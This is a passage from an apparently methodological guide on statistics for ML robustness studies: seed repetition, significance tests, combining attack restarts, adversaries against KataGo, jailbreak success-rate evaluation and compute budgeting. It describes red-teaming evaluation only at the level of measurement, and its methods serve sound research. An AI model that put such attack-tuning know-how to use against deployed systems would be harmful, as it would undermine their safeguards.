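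Three runs per configuration are also too few for a test that uses only the order of the scores to reach significance at the 5% level. The strongest result such a test can give is that all three runs of A beat all three of B, or the reverse. Six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these separate the groups completely, so equally good configurations would produce a result this strong 10% of the time. With four runs each, the figure falls to 2.9%. A t-test can reach significance with three runs, but only because it assumes that the scores are normally distributed.

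### Varying more than the seed

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible in every repetition: the initial weights, data order, augmentation, the split between training and test data, and the hyperparameter search. They examined these sources in five tasks, including image classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For most sources, they trained 200 models, varying only that source, and they repeated each type of hyperparameter search 20 times. Randomness in the hyperparameter search contributed about as much variance as the initial weights.

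Using a new data split for each run adds variation between runs but makes their average more precise, because the luck of the individual splits averages out. With a fixed split or a single hyperparameter search, all the runs share some of the same luck. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied everything except the hyperparameter search, the average of an unlimited number of runs was as precise as that of between 2 and 100 repetitions, depending on the task, that each included a new search. One hundred runs took 21 hours with a single search, compared with 1,070 hours with a new search each time.

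Experimenters can follow this advice and still pair their runs by drawing a new split for each pair and using it for both configurations.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a test based on how often one algorithm, A, beats another, B. The experimenter pairs the runs of A and B and calculates the share of pairs that A wins. Resampling the pairs many times (the bootstrap) gives a 95% interval for the probability that A wins. The experimenter concludes that A is better if the interval's lower limit is above 0.5, which guards against luck, and its upper limit is above 0.75, which excludes improvements too small to matter.

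If scores are normal and equally variable, a winning probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of about 0.95σ. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that detecting this difference takes 29 runs of each algorithm. This is more than the 17 runs given above for a difference of 1σ, mainly because they require 95% power rather than 80%. In simulations with 50 runs of each algorithm, their test accepted about 5% of algorithms that were no better and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Accepting an algorithm only if its average rose by as much as a typical published improvement missed about 90% of meaningful improvements.

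The proposed test works less well for robustness scores that sometimes collapse, because it ignores the size of each win or loss. The method in the earlier example that collapses in one run out of ten would pass the test with enough runs, even though its average is lower than the stable method's. Someone who can train only one model and must rely on it may prefer the stable method.

### Using training logs

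Some of what experimenters record about a run besides its final score may indicate whether the run was lucky. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tested this with 450 runs, 50 for each combination of three architectures and three image datasets. The outcome was ordinary test accuracy, whose standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points.

Huang's method adjusts each score by an early measurement from the same run:

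adjusted score = score − θ × (early measurement − its average)

The coefficient θ describes how strongly the measurement and the final score move together within one architecture. If their correlation is ρ, the best θ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ². Huang measured the error on validation images one third of the way through training and fitted θ separately for each architecture. A joint fit could remove part of the real difference between architectures, because one may have a lower early error for the same reason that it ends up better. The adjustment changes only the width of the interval, and the reported difference is still the difference between the original averages.

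With 50 runs of each architecture, the intervals became 1.9% to 8.8% narrower in eight of nine comparisons and 1.4% wider in the ninth. The largest gain gives about the same precision as ten extra runs of each architecture. With ten runs each, all nine intervals became wider because the error in estimating θ outweighed the gain.

Searching the logs for the measurement with the strongest correlation increased the variance in six of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset, by as much as 41%. Each combination had between 672 and 1,719 candidate measurements. Some were useful in hindsight, but with so many candidates and only about 40 runs, the search mostly found coincidental correlations.

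Huang checked whether the adjusted intervals were too narrow by randomly dividing 50 runs of one architecture into two groups of 25. A test at the 5% level should find a difference between such groups about 5% of the time. It found one in 5.2% of cases on average, but in 7.1% for one combination. Adjustment is therefore likely to do more harm than good in a robustness study with three or five runs per configuration. The experiments also do not show whether early logs predict robust accuracy as well as they predict ordinary accuracy.

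### What to publish

Researchers should publish the score of every run, since an average and standard deviation can hide a run that collapsed. With individual scores, readers can also pool results from several studies or apply a different test. Researchers should also state the number of runs and what differed between them. For a language model, this includes whether each run repeated the pretraining or only the post-training.

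The published interval should come from variation between runs, not between test inputs. For architecture A in the invented table, a complete report would be: "53, 57, 52 and 54; four training runs with new initial weights and data order; average 54%; 95% interval over runs 50.6% to 57.4%." This interval uses only A's own four scores. A label such as "54 ± 1.1" is ambiguous because the second number could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half of a confidence interval. If it is the standard error from three runs, the range contains the true average only 58% of the time.

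When several configurations perform too similarly to tell apart, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting all of them, not just the one with the highest average. A study that uses training logs to adjust its intervals should also publish the unadjusted intervals and name the measurement it used, as Huang advises.

Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the number of runs, because someone who keeps adding seeds until a difference becomes significant will find false differences more often than the stated 5%. *Memory or a Clock?* avoided this by fixing its 30 seeds in a plan written before the main runs began. Three seeds came from the pilot and 27 from a random number generator. The plan also named the two architectures, the task and the length of training. When a computer restart and a memory shortage interrupted two runs, the experimenter repeated them with the same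 seeds and kept the partial results.

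## How should repeated attacks be combined with repeated training?

An attack on a trained model is a search for inputs that make the model fail. Many attacks start from a random point, so a second attempt, called a restart, can succeed where the first failed. An experimenter who trains several models and attacks each one several times should keep the strongest attack result for each model, then report the mean and spread of those results across models.

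A claim about a configuration concerns the average over its training runs, but a claim about one model's robustness concerns the most damage an attacker can do within stated limits. If one restart finds a harmful perturbation, that perturbation exists, however many other restarts missed it. Averaging random tests cannot replace the search. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests have a chance of just under 0.1% of finding a failure. One of their definitions of robustness takes the worst error that any permitted perturbation causes on each input, then averages over inputs. For a configuration, we add an average over training runs:

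robustness of a configuration = average over runs of [average over inputs of (worst result over attacks)]

An estimate of robustness from too few training runs is imprecise, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. Running too few restarts of the attack, however, makes every model look at least as robust as it is, and usually more so. An experimenter who trains twelve models and attacks each one once may therefore get a precise estimate of average robustness that is too high.

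### Three models with four restarts each

The following robust accuracies, in per cent, are invented. They come from three training runs of architecture A, each attacked four times.

| Training run | Restart 1 | Restart 2 | Restart 3 | Restart 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 54 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| 2 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 3 | 56 | 46 | 54 | 56 | 53 | 46 |

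The lowest scores of the three runs average 50%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average estimates how well a typical run of A withstands an attacker who can try four times.

Averaging all twelve scores gives 53%, which is what an attacker with only one attempt would find on average. Taking the lowest score gives 46%, which describes the weakest model in this experiment. It would tend to fall as the experimenter trained more models, even with the same architecture.

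How the scores are combined can reverse a comparison. Suppose architecture B scores 52% in every restart on every run. Averaging all the scores puts A ahead by 1 point, but counting only the strongest attack on each model puts B ahead by 2 points. Treating A's twelve scores as independent would also be pseudoreplication. It gives their average a standard error of 0.9 points, whereas the average of the lowest score from each of its three runs has a standard error of 2.3 points.

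For image classifiers, even the lowest score in each row may be too high. An attacker can use a different restart for each image, so an image counts as robust only if every restart fails to break it. If two restarts each break 45 of 100 images, and 40 of those are the same, together they break 50. Robust accuracy is then 50%, although each restart alone would give 55%. AutoAttack combines its four component attacks the same way, running each one only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

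Keeping the strongest result tends to overstate an attack's success when the scores are noisy. If four adversaries each have a true win rate of 70% against a game-playing program and each plays 100 games, the highest observed win rate will be nearly 5 percentage points too high on average. Estimating the chosen adversary's win rate from new games would remove this selection bias.

With language models, mistakes by the automatic judge can accumulate over repeated attacks. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of refusals as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, about half of the prompts that a model always refuses will have at least one false success after 35 attempts. The experimenter should therefore check the successes that determine the result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that studies should report the distribution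 of jailbreak success over an attack's settings rather than the result for one setting.

### Two published examples

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) summarizes training runs and attacks differently. For each training setup, the researchers trained 21 agents, attacked them all, and reported the agent with the median robustness. For each agent, they kept the lowest reward that any attack produced. If the scores are normally distributed, the median of 21 agents has a little more than a quarter of the standard deviation of a single agent's score. But the median can hide failures, because even if a method collapses in eight of the 21 runs, the median still comes from a run that didn't collapse.

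Worst-case scores can vary much more between runs than average scores do. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained a control program for four simulated robots that must reach their goals without blocking each other. Ahmed repeated the final fine-tuning stage with three seeds and tested each version under 21 attack settings. The share of robots that reached their goals, averaged over the settings, was 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6% (standard deviation 0.3 points). In each version's worst setting, it was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% (standard deviation 6.0 points).

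Some of that larger spread comes from testing each setting on only 30 episodes. With four robots per episode, chance alone could contribute a standard deviation of about 4 points. Even so, an experimenter who chooses the number of training runs based on the spread of the average scores would train far too few to compare worst cases.

### Repeating an attack on a fixed model

In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) measured how much AutoAttack's own randomness affects its results by attacking each of four trained models with four random seeds.

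| Dataset and network | Limit on the perturbation | Robust accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across attack seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Change to each colour value | 62.82 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Overall size of the change | 78.80 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Change to each colour value | 28.84 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Change to each colour value | 25.31 | 0.010 |

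On CIFAR-10, 0.016 points corresponds to fewer than two of the 10,000 test images. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports a similarly small spread for a partly learned attack. On each of four fixed models, four runs of the attack gave robust accuracies within 0.02 points of each other.

These figures don't measure variation between training runs, because all four attack seeds tested the same weights. The single-step adversarial training experiments described earlier also used AutoAttack and a WRN-28-10 network, but they retrained the network, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.54 points. That spread is more than 30 times as large, though the comparison is rough because the training methods and perturbation sizes differed. Repeating the attack on one of Pan's collapsed networks would probably have given about 7.5% every time, although other runs of the same method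 scored about 50.7%.

A small spread between restarts does not show that the attack has found the worst case. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 images are vulnerable but hard to break, and that each restart independently has a 20% chance of breaking each one. A single restart breaks about 200, and the scores of separate restarts have a standard deviation of only 0.13 points. Ten restarts together break about 893, so robust accuracy is about 6.9 points lower than a single restart would suggest.

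Croce and colleagues found a model whose robustness AutoAttack had substantially overestimated. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Running one of the component attacks with 30 restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. To flag such cases, Croce and colleagues have since added a warning to AutoAttack. It appears when the component that uses only the model's outputs lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the components that use the network's internal calculations. Normally, it should lower accuracy very little further, because the other components use more information about the model.

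### Equal effort on every model

If an experimenter uses one restart on architecture A and ten on architecture B, B will look weaker even if the two are equally robust. In the example with 1,000 vulnerable images, the false gap would be 6.9 points. Retraining both architectures more times would not remove this gap, because the bias is systematic.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 57.2% against an attack without restarts. An outside researcher attacked the network with 1,000 restarts on a subset of 1,000 images and found an accuracy of 52.9%. Part of the drop could come from the choice of images, since an accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even at 52.9%, the network leads by 7.1 points over a baseline that faced a weaker attack. The weaker attack favoured the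 baseline, so the difference in attacks cannot explain the lead.

Besides the number of restarts, researchers choose an attack's settings, often by trying several on one model. An attack tuned on the first run of A may work less well on the other runs of A and on every run of B, which makes those models look more robust than they are. Carlini and colleagues warn that existing attacks with default settings are insufficient for testing a new defence, because the attacks' developers adapted them to earlier defences. Croce and colleagues see a similar risk that new attacks habitually tested on the same two published models may come to exploit those models' peculiarities. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, the prompts selected for one model worked less often on models from other pretraining runs.

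Tseng and colleagues observed a much larger loss between two versions of the Go program KataGo. An adversary trained against the December 2023 version won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo's developer then added positions from this adversary's games to the training data, and the same adversary won only 3% of games against the May 2024 version. Testing the May version with only the old adversary would have missed most of its weakness, since a new adversary trained against it won 75% of games. The transformer described earlier likewise resisted the original adversary until that adversary was trained against it.

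The attack should therefore be adapted to each model, with the same budget for every model. The budget includes restarts, the search for good settings and, if the attacker is a trained network, its training. An experimenter can tune the attack on each model separately, or tune one attack on extra training runs of every configuration and leave those runs out of the comparison. The second approach treats the configurations equally but may miss weaknesses specific to one run.

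An equal budget doesn't guarantee an equally effective attack, because some models are harder to search. Reporting robustness at several budgets helps reveal this. If one model's score is still falling when the budget runs out, the comparison needs a larger budget.

Restarting one attack more times also cannot replace running a different attack. In Ahmed's experiments, the unprotected control program still had a success rate of 72.5% under a ten-step attack with five restarts, but a one-step attack with the same perturbation limit reduced the rate to 2.5%.

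### Adversaries that get stuck

A trained adversary can fail completely for reasons unrelated to the model it attacks. Tseng and colleagues encountered this when they tried to make KataGo robust over nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary further against the improved version. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had relatively low win rates against the versions they were trained to attack when those versions searched at least 16 visits per move. Judged by these results alone, the versions from these rounds would appear more robust than the others.

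The adversary from round 9 beat all the programs, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore guess that the three programs were no more robust than the final one, and that the adversaries trained against them had become stuck refining a strategy that only partly worked. The three programs may also have been harder to attack, in that an adversary needed longer training to find a winning strategy. This is difficult to tell because the adversaries in rounds 6 and 8 each trained for about 300 GPU-days, compared with about 1,000 in round 9, and the researchers had no consistent rule for when to stop.

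Estimates of the final program's robustness can depend heavily on which adversary is used. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against it from different starting points. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. Tested against either one alone, the program would have looked robust at 4,096 visits, but the adversary from round 9 won 59% of games at that setting. The three win rates average 23%, but an attacker who had all three adversaries would use the best one.

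An adversary's progress during training doesn't reliably show whether it is stuck. The original adversary against KataGo made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply. One of the later adversaries improved fairly steadily before levelling off, and Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether further training would have produced a similar jump.

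Adversaries that get stuck in training can make equally weak architectures look different. Suppose every model is equally weak, an adversary wins 60% of games if its training succeeds and 5% if it gets stuck, and a third of adversaries get stuck. An experimenter who trains one model per architecture and one adversary per model will see a false gap of 55 percentage points in 44% of comparisons between two architectures. With three independent adversaries per model, and each model scored against the strongest, all three get stuck for only one model in 27, and the share of comparisons with a false gap falls to 7%.

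Training more models but only one adversary for each would mix variation between models with variation between adversaries. The scores would differ widely between runs, and the experimenter might mistake chance differences between adversaries for seed variance. Separating the two requires several adversaries per model, preferably with different starting points, since adversaries that share a starting point may get stuck in the same way.

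The experimenter should also test every adversary against every model, as Tseng and colleagues did across their nine rounds. This requires new games but no new training. If an adversary trained against one run also beats a run that had seemed robust, that run seemed robust only because the earlier search failed to find a successful attack.

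## What does repetition cost, and what can replace it?

For a study that trains and attacks every model separately, the cost is

cost = configurations × runs × (training + restarts × cost per attack + scoring)

Suppose an experimenter compares two configurations with five runs each. For each model, training takes 10 GPU-hours, four attack restarts take 2 each, and scoring takes 1. The total is 2 × 5 × (10 + 8 + 1), or 190 GPU-hours. A study of ordinary accuracy runs no attacks, so the same ten models would take 110 GPU-hours.

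Each new run adds to the compute needed for attacks. The experimenter can reuse the test images but not the perturbations, because those made for one model may miss the weaknesses of the next. Robust training also takes more compute than ordinary training. If the search for each perturbation takes ten steps, every batch goes forwards and backwards through the network about eleven times instead of once.

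### The price of five runs

The Go experiments of Tseng and colleagues show how large the attack term can be. Their 16-layer transformer took 563 GPU-days to train on V100s, an older type of GPU, and the adversary that beat it took 409 more. The small convolutional network used for comparison took 121. They trained no adversary specifically against that network, so the table includes an assumed 409 GPU-days for one.

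| What the experimenter repeats | One run (V100 GPU-days) | Five runs (V100 GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer and its adversary | 972 | 4,860 |
| Small convolutional network and an adversary | 530 | 2,650 |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries, from the existing KataGo network | 5,396 | 26,980 |
| The same, including the original KataGo network and the first adversary | 29,301 | 146,505 |

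Comparing the two architectures with five runs each would take 7,510 GPU-days, slightly more than half of them for the attacks. Using three adversaries per model, in case some get stuck, would raise the total to 15,690 GPU-days and the attacks' share to 78%.

In the nine rounds of adversarial training, the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days to train, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days for KataGo itself. Most of the adversaries' compute counts toward the training term of the formula, because KataGo learned from games against the earlier adversaries. Only the last adversary, which took 1,005 GPU-days, was used purely as a test. Five complete repetitions, including retraining the original KataGo network, would take about 400 years on one GPU.

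Starting from an existing adversary saves much of this compute. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, while two later ones that started from it took 211 and 409. The 211 GPU-day adversary stopped improving and rarely won when KataGo searched deeply, so using less compute can also mean a weaker test. The transformer's adversary also often beat the small convolutional network, which it had never trained against, so trying an existing adversary first can sometimes make training a new one unnecessary.

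When robustness is measured by formal verification, scoring can take more computation than any other step. Le and Cao allowed five minutes for each of 100 images, so verifying one network at one ε could take up to 8.3 hours. They tested ten MNIST networks at three values of ε and ten Mars networks at six, so the full grid could take up to 750 hours on a quarter of an H100 GPU. They say they tested only a few seeds and a single architecture because verification takes so much computation.

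For large language models, pretraining usually takes the most compute. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter language models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the seed for the initial weights. By the common estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, each run took about 9 × 10²¹ operations. A single A100 GPU working at 40% to 50% of its peak speed would need roughly 16,000 to 20,000 hours to complete one run.

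Testing such a model with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts takes very little compute compared with pretraining it. Generating twenty 500-token answers to each of the 3,212 prompts in Chang and colleagues' experiment would take about one 20,000th as many operations as pretraining. An attack that searches for new prompts against each model takes far more compute than a fixed list, because it runs the model many times for every prompt.

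### Dividing a budget between runs and inputs

With a fixed budget, testing each model on more inputs leaves less money for training models. The best division depends on four quantities:

- C_model, the cost of training a model and of any attack preparation that doesn't depend on the number of inputs
- C_input, the cost of attacking and scoring one input
- V_run, the variance of the true scores between runs
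- V_input, the variance of the result on one input for a given model

If each of n models faces m randomly chosen inputs, the variance of the average score and the total cost are

variance = (V_run + V_input/m)/n

cost = n × (C_model + m × C_input)

Multiplying the two removes n:

variance × cost = V_run × C_model + V_input × C_input + m × V_run × C_input + V_input × C_model/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

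best m = √[(C_model × V_input)/(C_input × V_run)]

The budget then determines n. More inputs per model are worthwhile when models are expensive or inputs are noisy, and fewer when inputs are expensive or runs differ widely.

Le and Cao's MNIST networks at ε = 0.007 are an extreme case, with an estimated true standard deviation between runs of 28.8 points, so V_run is 0.288², or 0.083. A network that certifies a share p of images has an input variance of p(1 − p). These networks certify 54.3% of images on average, so their mean input variance is 0.543 × 0.457 − 0.083, or 0.165. If training took one hour (an invented figure) and every proof took the full five minutes, the best number of images per network would be √(12 × 0.165/0.083), or about five.

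The following designs all fit into 93 hours, the cost of ten networks with 100 images each.

| Images per network | Networks | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 65 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 35 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 |

Five images per network would more than halve the standard error for the same money. Each network needs its own random sample, since otherwise all 65 results would depend on the same five images. This design is suited to estimating a configuration's average, but it gives little information about any individual network. Le and Cao needed many images per network because they also wanted to know whether a network that did unusually well on some images would do so on others.

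The best number of images to attack is very different for networks with single-step adversarial training. Suppose their robust accuracy is 74% with a true standard deviation of 0.3 points, training takes an hour, and attacking an image takes one second. The best number is then about 8,800, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

Language models are a similar case, because pretraining another model takes far more compute than testing it on more questions. Madaan and colleagues tested their ten models on subsets of 100 questions, which other researchers had selected to reduce the compute that benchmarks require. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points on the full test to 2.06 on the subset. Compensating for that increase would take about 96 times as many pretraining runs. HellaSwag measures ordinary ability,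 but the same tradeoff between questions and training runs applies to a jailbreak test.

Some repetition of inputs is still wasteful. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, with 20 answers per prompt, variation among answers alone gave a model's average non-refusal rate a standard error of 0.15 points. With one answer per prompt, that figure would be 0.67 points, but the total standard error would rise only from 3.44 to 3.50. The researchers needed 20 answers to compare models prompt by prompt, but a study of overall rates could collect far fewer.

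The formula doesn't apply to attack restarts. Extra restarts mainly remove a bias, so the experimenter should first set the number of restarts high enough that the score stops falling, then divide the rest of the budget.

The two configurations don't need the same number of runs. For a fixed compute budget, the variance of their difference is smallest when the number of runs of each is proportional to its standard deviation divided by the square root of the compute per run. RepNoise and BECON, the two defences against harmful fine-tuning, had standard deviations of 14.84 and 1.66 points in one setting. If their runs take equal compute, splitting 20 runs equally would give a standard error of 4.7 points, whereas 18 runs of RepNoise and two of BECON would give 3.7. The unequal split is risky because the standard deviations come from only three runs each, and two runs of BECON would hardly show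 whether its estimate was wrong.

A less noisy score can also replace some runs. Madaan and colleagues compared the share of correct answers with a continuous score, usually the probability the model gives to the answer it chooses. Relative to its mean, the continuous score varied less between seeds on all ten benchmarks they compared. This doesn't prove that it distinguishes configurations better, because the differences between them may also be smaller. The continuous score also changed more steadily during training on most benchmarks, but less steadily on two, including a set of school mathematics problems.

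For image classifiers, an experimenter could report the average critical ε instead of the share of images whose critical ε is above one threshold. Small shifts in margins would then change the score only slightly. Finding the critical ε takes several proofs or attacks per image, so each image would require more computation.

### Repeating only some configurations

If a study has too many configurations to repeat them all, the researchers can repeat the ones its main conclusion depends on. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, examined whether language models learn better after a short warm-up on artificial sequences such as nested brackets. They tested models with 500 million to seven billion parameters on several mixtures of training text. On one mixture, they trained the three-billion-parameter model three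 times with the warm-up and three times without it. They ran every other configuration once.

At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, the four additional runs took about half as much computation as a single run of the largest model.

The three seeds measure the spread for one size and one mixture. Applying that spread to other configurations assumes that they vary by the same amount, which was untrue for RepNoise and BECON. The choice of what to repeat also matters. The warm-up raised average benchmark scores by at least 0.6 points in nine of 12 combinations of size and mixture. The main exception was the OLMo3 mixture, where scores changed by −0.5 and 0.0 points at the two larger of three sizes. The repeated runs used a different mixture, so they don't show whether the warm-up affects OLMo3 differently or the OLMo3 runs were unlucky.

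Even with one run each, the 12 combinations support the general claim that the warm-up helps. Ten of the changes were positive, one was negative and one was about zero. If the warm-up had no effect and the combinations were independent, at least ten of the 11 that changed would be positive 0.6% of the time. The combinations may not be independent, because runs of the same size may have started from the same warmed-up weights.

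Yamaguchi and colleagues judged the unrepeated configurations by the variation between checkpoints of one run, calling a gain stable if its mean exceeded its standard deviation across the second half of training. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) similarly computes confidence intervals for four language-model architectures from each model's last three checkpoints, at 90, 95 and 100 billion tokens. Some intervals overlap, and the paper concludes that the ranking could change with another random initialization.

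Overlap between these intervals is a good reason to doubt a difference, but a gap would not establish one. The three checkpoints share their initial weights and at least 90% of their training, so a run that scores well by chance at one is likely to do so at all three. In Verma's experiments, variation between checkpoints could not replace variation between seeds.

### Repeating smaller models

Another substitute is to train small versions of the models many times and the large ones once. This assumes that seed variance is about the same at both sizes and that the effect under study exists at both.

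The evidence on the first assumption is mixed. In *PolyPythias*, outliers appeared only at the largest size, and in Jordan's fine-tuning experiments the larger BERT model varied more between runs. But in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the pretraining run on which prompts worked was slightly smaller at one billion parameters than at smaller sizes.

Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between their seven-billion-parameter models stayed fairly constant as the models improved, and suggested that their estimates may also apply to longer training. They repeated pretraining at only one model size, so their results don't show how the spread depends on size.

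None of these experiments measured how the variance of an attack success rate changes across a wide range of model sizes, so a standard deviation measured on small models is a guess for large ones. An experimenter who uses it should check whether the conclusion would still hold if the true standard deviation were two or three times as large.

The second assumption can fail completely. Tseng and colleagues tested their adversaries on smaller Go boards, where games take less compute to generate. The characteristic attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 × 11 for the most successful adversaries and 15 × 15 for the least successful. The adversaries also won on 7 × 7 and 8 × 8 boards, but in what looked like ordinary games. Repeating the experiment on those boards, however many times, would have missed the weakness or counted unrelated wins. Tseng and colleagues recommend boards of at least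 13 × 13 to researchers who lack the compute for 19 × 19.

### Repeating only part of training

Researchers often repeat only fine-tuning because pretraining costs so much more. However many post-training runs they add, the error from using a single pretraining run remains, as the formula for two levels of training shows. The square-root rule gives the best compromise, with post-training runs in the place of inputs:

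best number of post-training runs per base model = √[(cost of pretraining × V_post)/(cost of post-training × V_pre)]

Chang and colleagues' figures imply a V_post of 4.37 and a V_pre of 7.47. With these values, the best number of post-training runs per pretraining run is 2.4 if pretraining costs ten times as much as post-training and attacking one model, and 7.6 if it costs a hundred times as much.

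In the first case, post-training and attacking one model uses one unit of a 36-unit budget. Pretraining once leaves enough for 26 post-training runs, and the standard error of the average non-refusal rate is 2.8 points. Pretraining three times and post-training each base model twice uses the same budget and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. The first design produces more than four times as many models, but its average is less precise and it gives no estimate of V_pre.

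Branching is a compromise between repeating the whole training run and repeating only fine-tuning. The experimenter trains one model part of the way, copies it, and continues each copy with a new data order. If five copies share the first 80% of training, they take 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times the compute of one run, instead of five times.

The copies also share the effects of any randomness in that first 80% of training. Kwok and colleagues found that a single small change to the weights had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training, which suggests that late branches may end up too similar. Summers and Dinneen, however, got nearly the full spread of accuracy when they introduced continuing randomness after 50 of 500 passes. But five copies that share only that first tenth of training still take 4.6 times as much compute as one run, so branching early enough to capture most of the variance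 may save little.

Comparing late branches can still show whether a change to the last phase of training improves the robustness of this particular model, but not how the same change would affect a model trained from another start.

### Released models with several seeds

Some organizations have already repeated pretraining and published the models. *The MultiBERTs* provides 25 runs of BERT, and *PolyPythias* provides ten runs at each of five sizes. DataDecide, the collection that Chang and colleagues used, has three runs for each of 25 datasets. By the same estimate as before, the 75 DataDecide models with one billion parameters took about as much computation as five of Madaan and colleagues' runs.

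Experimenters who download base models don't pay for pretraining, so the best way for them to estimate an average is to post-train each available model once before post-training any of them twice. If they apply two safety-training methods to each of ten base models, the paired comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences. With 25 base models, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

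Researchers cannot use these collections to test a new architecture or pretraining method, because the developers already chose both. The models are also small by present standards. BERT fills in missing words and is not a chatbot, so researchers usually turn it into a classifier before attacking it. They still have to do the post-training and run the attacks themselves, and testing two safety-training methods on each of ten base models requires 20 attacks.

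The models are most useful for estimating seed variance for a new attack or robustness measure. Researchers can use that estimate to plan a study of larger models, though it may not hold at that scale. Three runs per dataset give a poor estimate for any single dataset, but pooling the runs from all 25 datasets provides 50 degrees of freedom, if seed variance is similar across them.

### Wording claims under a compute limit

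Sometimes researchers lack the resources for even a second run. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) developed an attack for when the attacker cannot query the target. They train a network to generate perturbations that fool a substitute classifier, then apply them to the target. They trained ten ordinary image classifiers per architecture as targets and reported the spread, but they write in an appendix that "we could only train a single robust target model per architecture".

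The same appendix says that repeating the attacks would also have taken too much compute, but the main text reports the random attack results as averages over five runs. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the attacks' randomness has been averaged out of the published figures.

Using one target per architecture is less of a problem for the paper's main claim, which is about attacks. The new attack fooled each of ten robust classifiers more often than any competing attack did. All the attacks were run on the same targets, so an unusually weak target would have helped all of them. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the attack, because its generator is a trained network with its own seed.

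Bose and colleagues' new attack caused an error rate of 52.2% on the robust ResNet-18 and 41.4% on the robust DenseNet-121. This DenseNet-121 therefore resisted the attack better than this ResNet-18, but the result is much weaker evidence that DenseNets are more robust in general. With one target of each architecture, the gap of 10.8 points would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation between runs were below 3.9 points. Against ordinary classifiers, the attack's error rates had a standard deviation between targets of at most 1.5 points in the main results, but most of those rates were above 90%, which left little room for variation. The standard deviation reached 4.9 points in an appendix experiment with a different substitute classifier, so the gap could be due to the particular runs.

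The number of runs belongs next to the claim, including in the abstract, because a reader who sees only a table of architectures may assume each row represents many models. A phrase such as "three fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model" is enough. Giving the largest seed standard deviation at which the result would still hold, like the 3.9 points above, also helps. Anyone who later measures the spread can then check the claim without repeating the whole study.

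Researchers can also use the same budget to train fewer configurations more than once. Instead of training one robust model for each of four architectures, they could train two for each of two architectures. Using four architectures is better for showing that an attack works on varied targets, but repeating runs is better for comparing architectures because it provides at least a rough estimate of the variation between runs.
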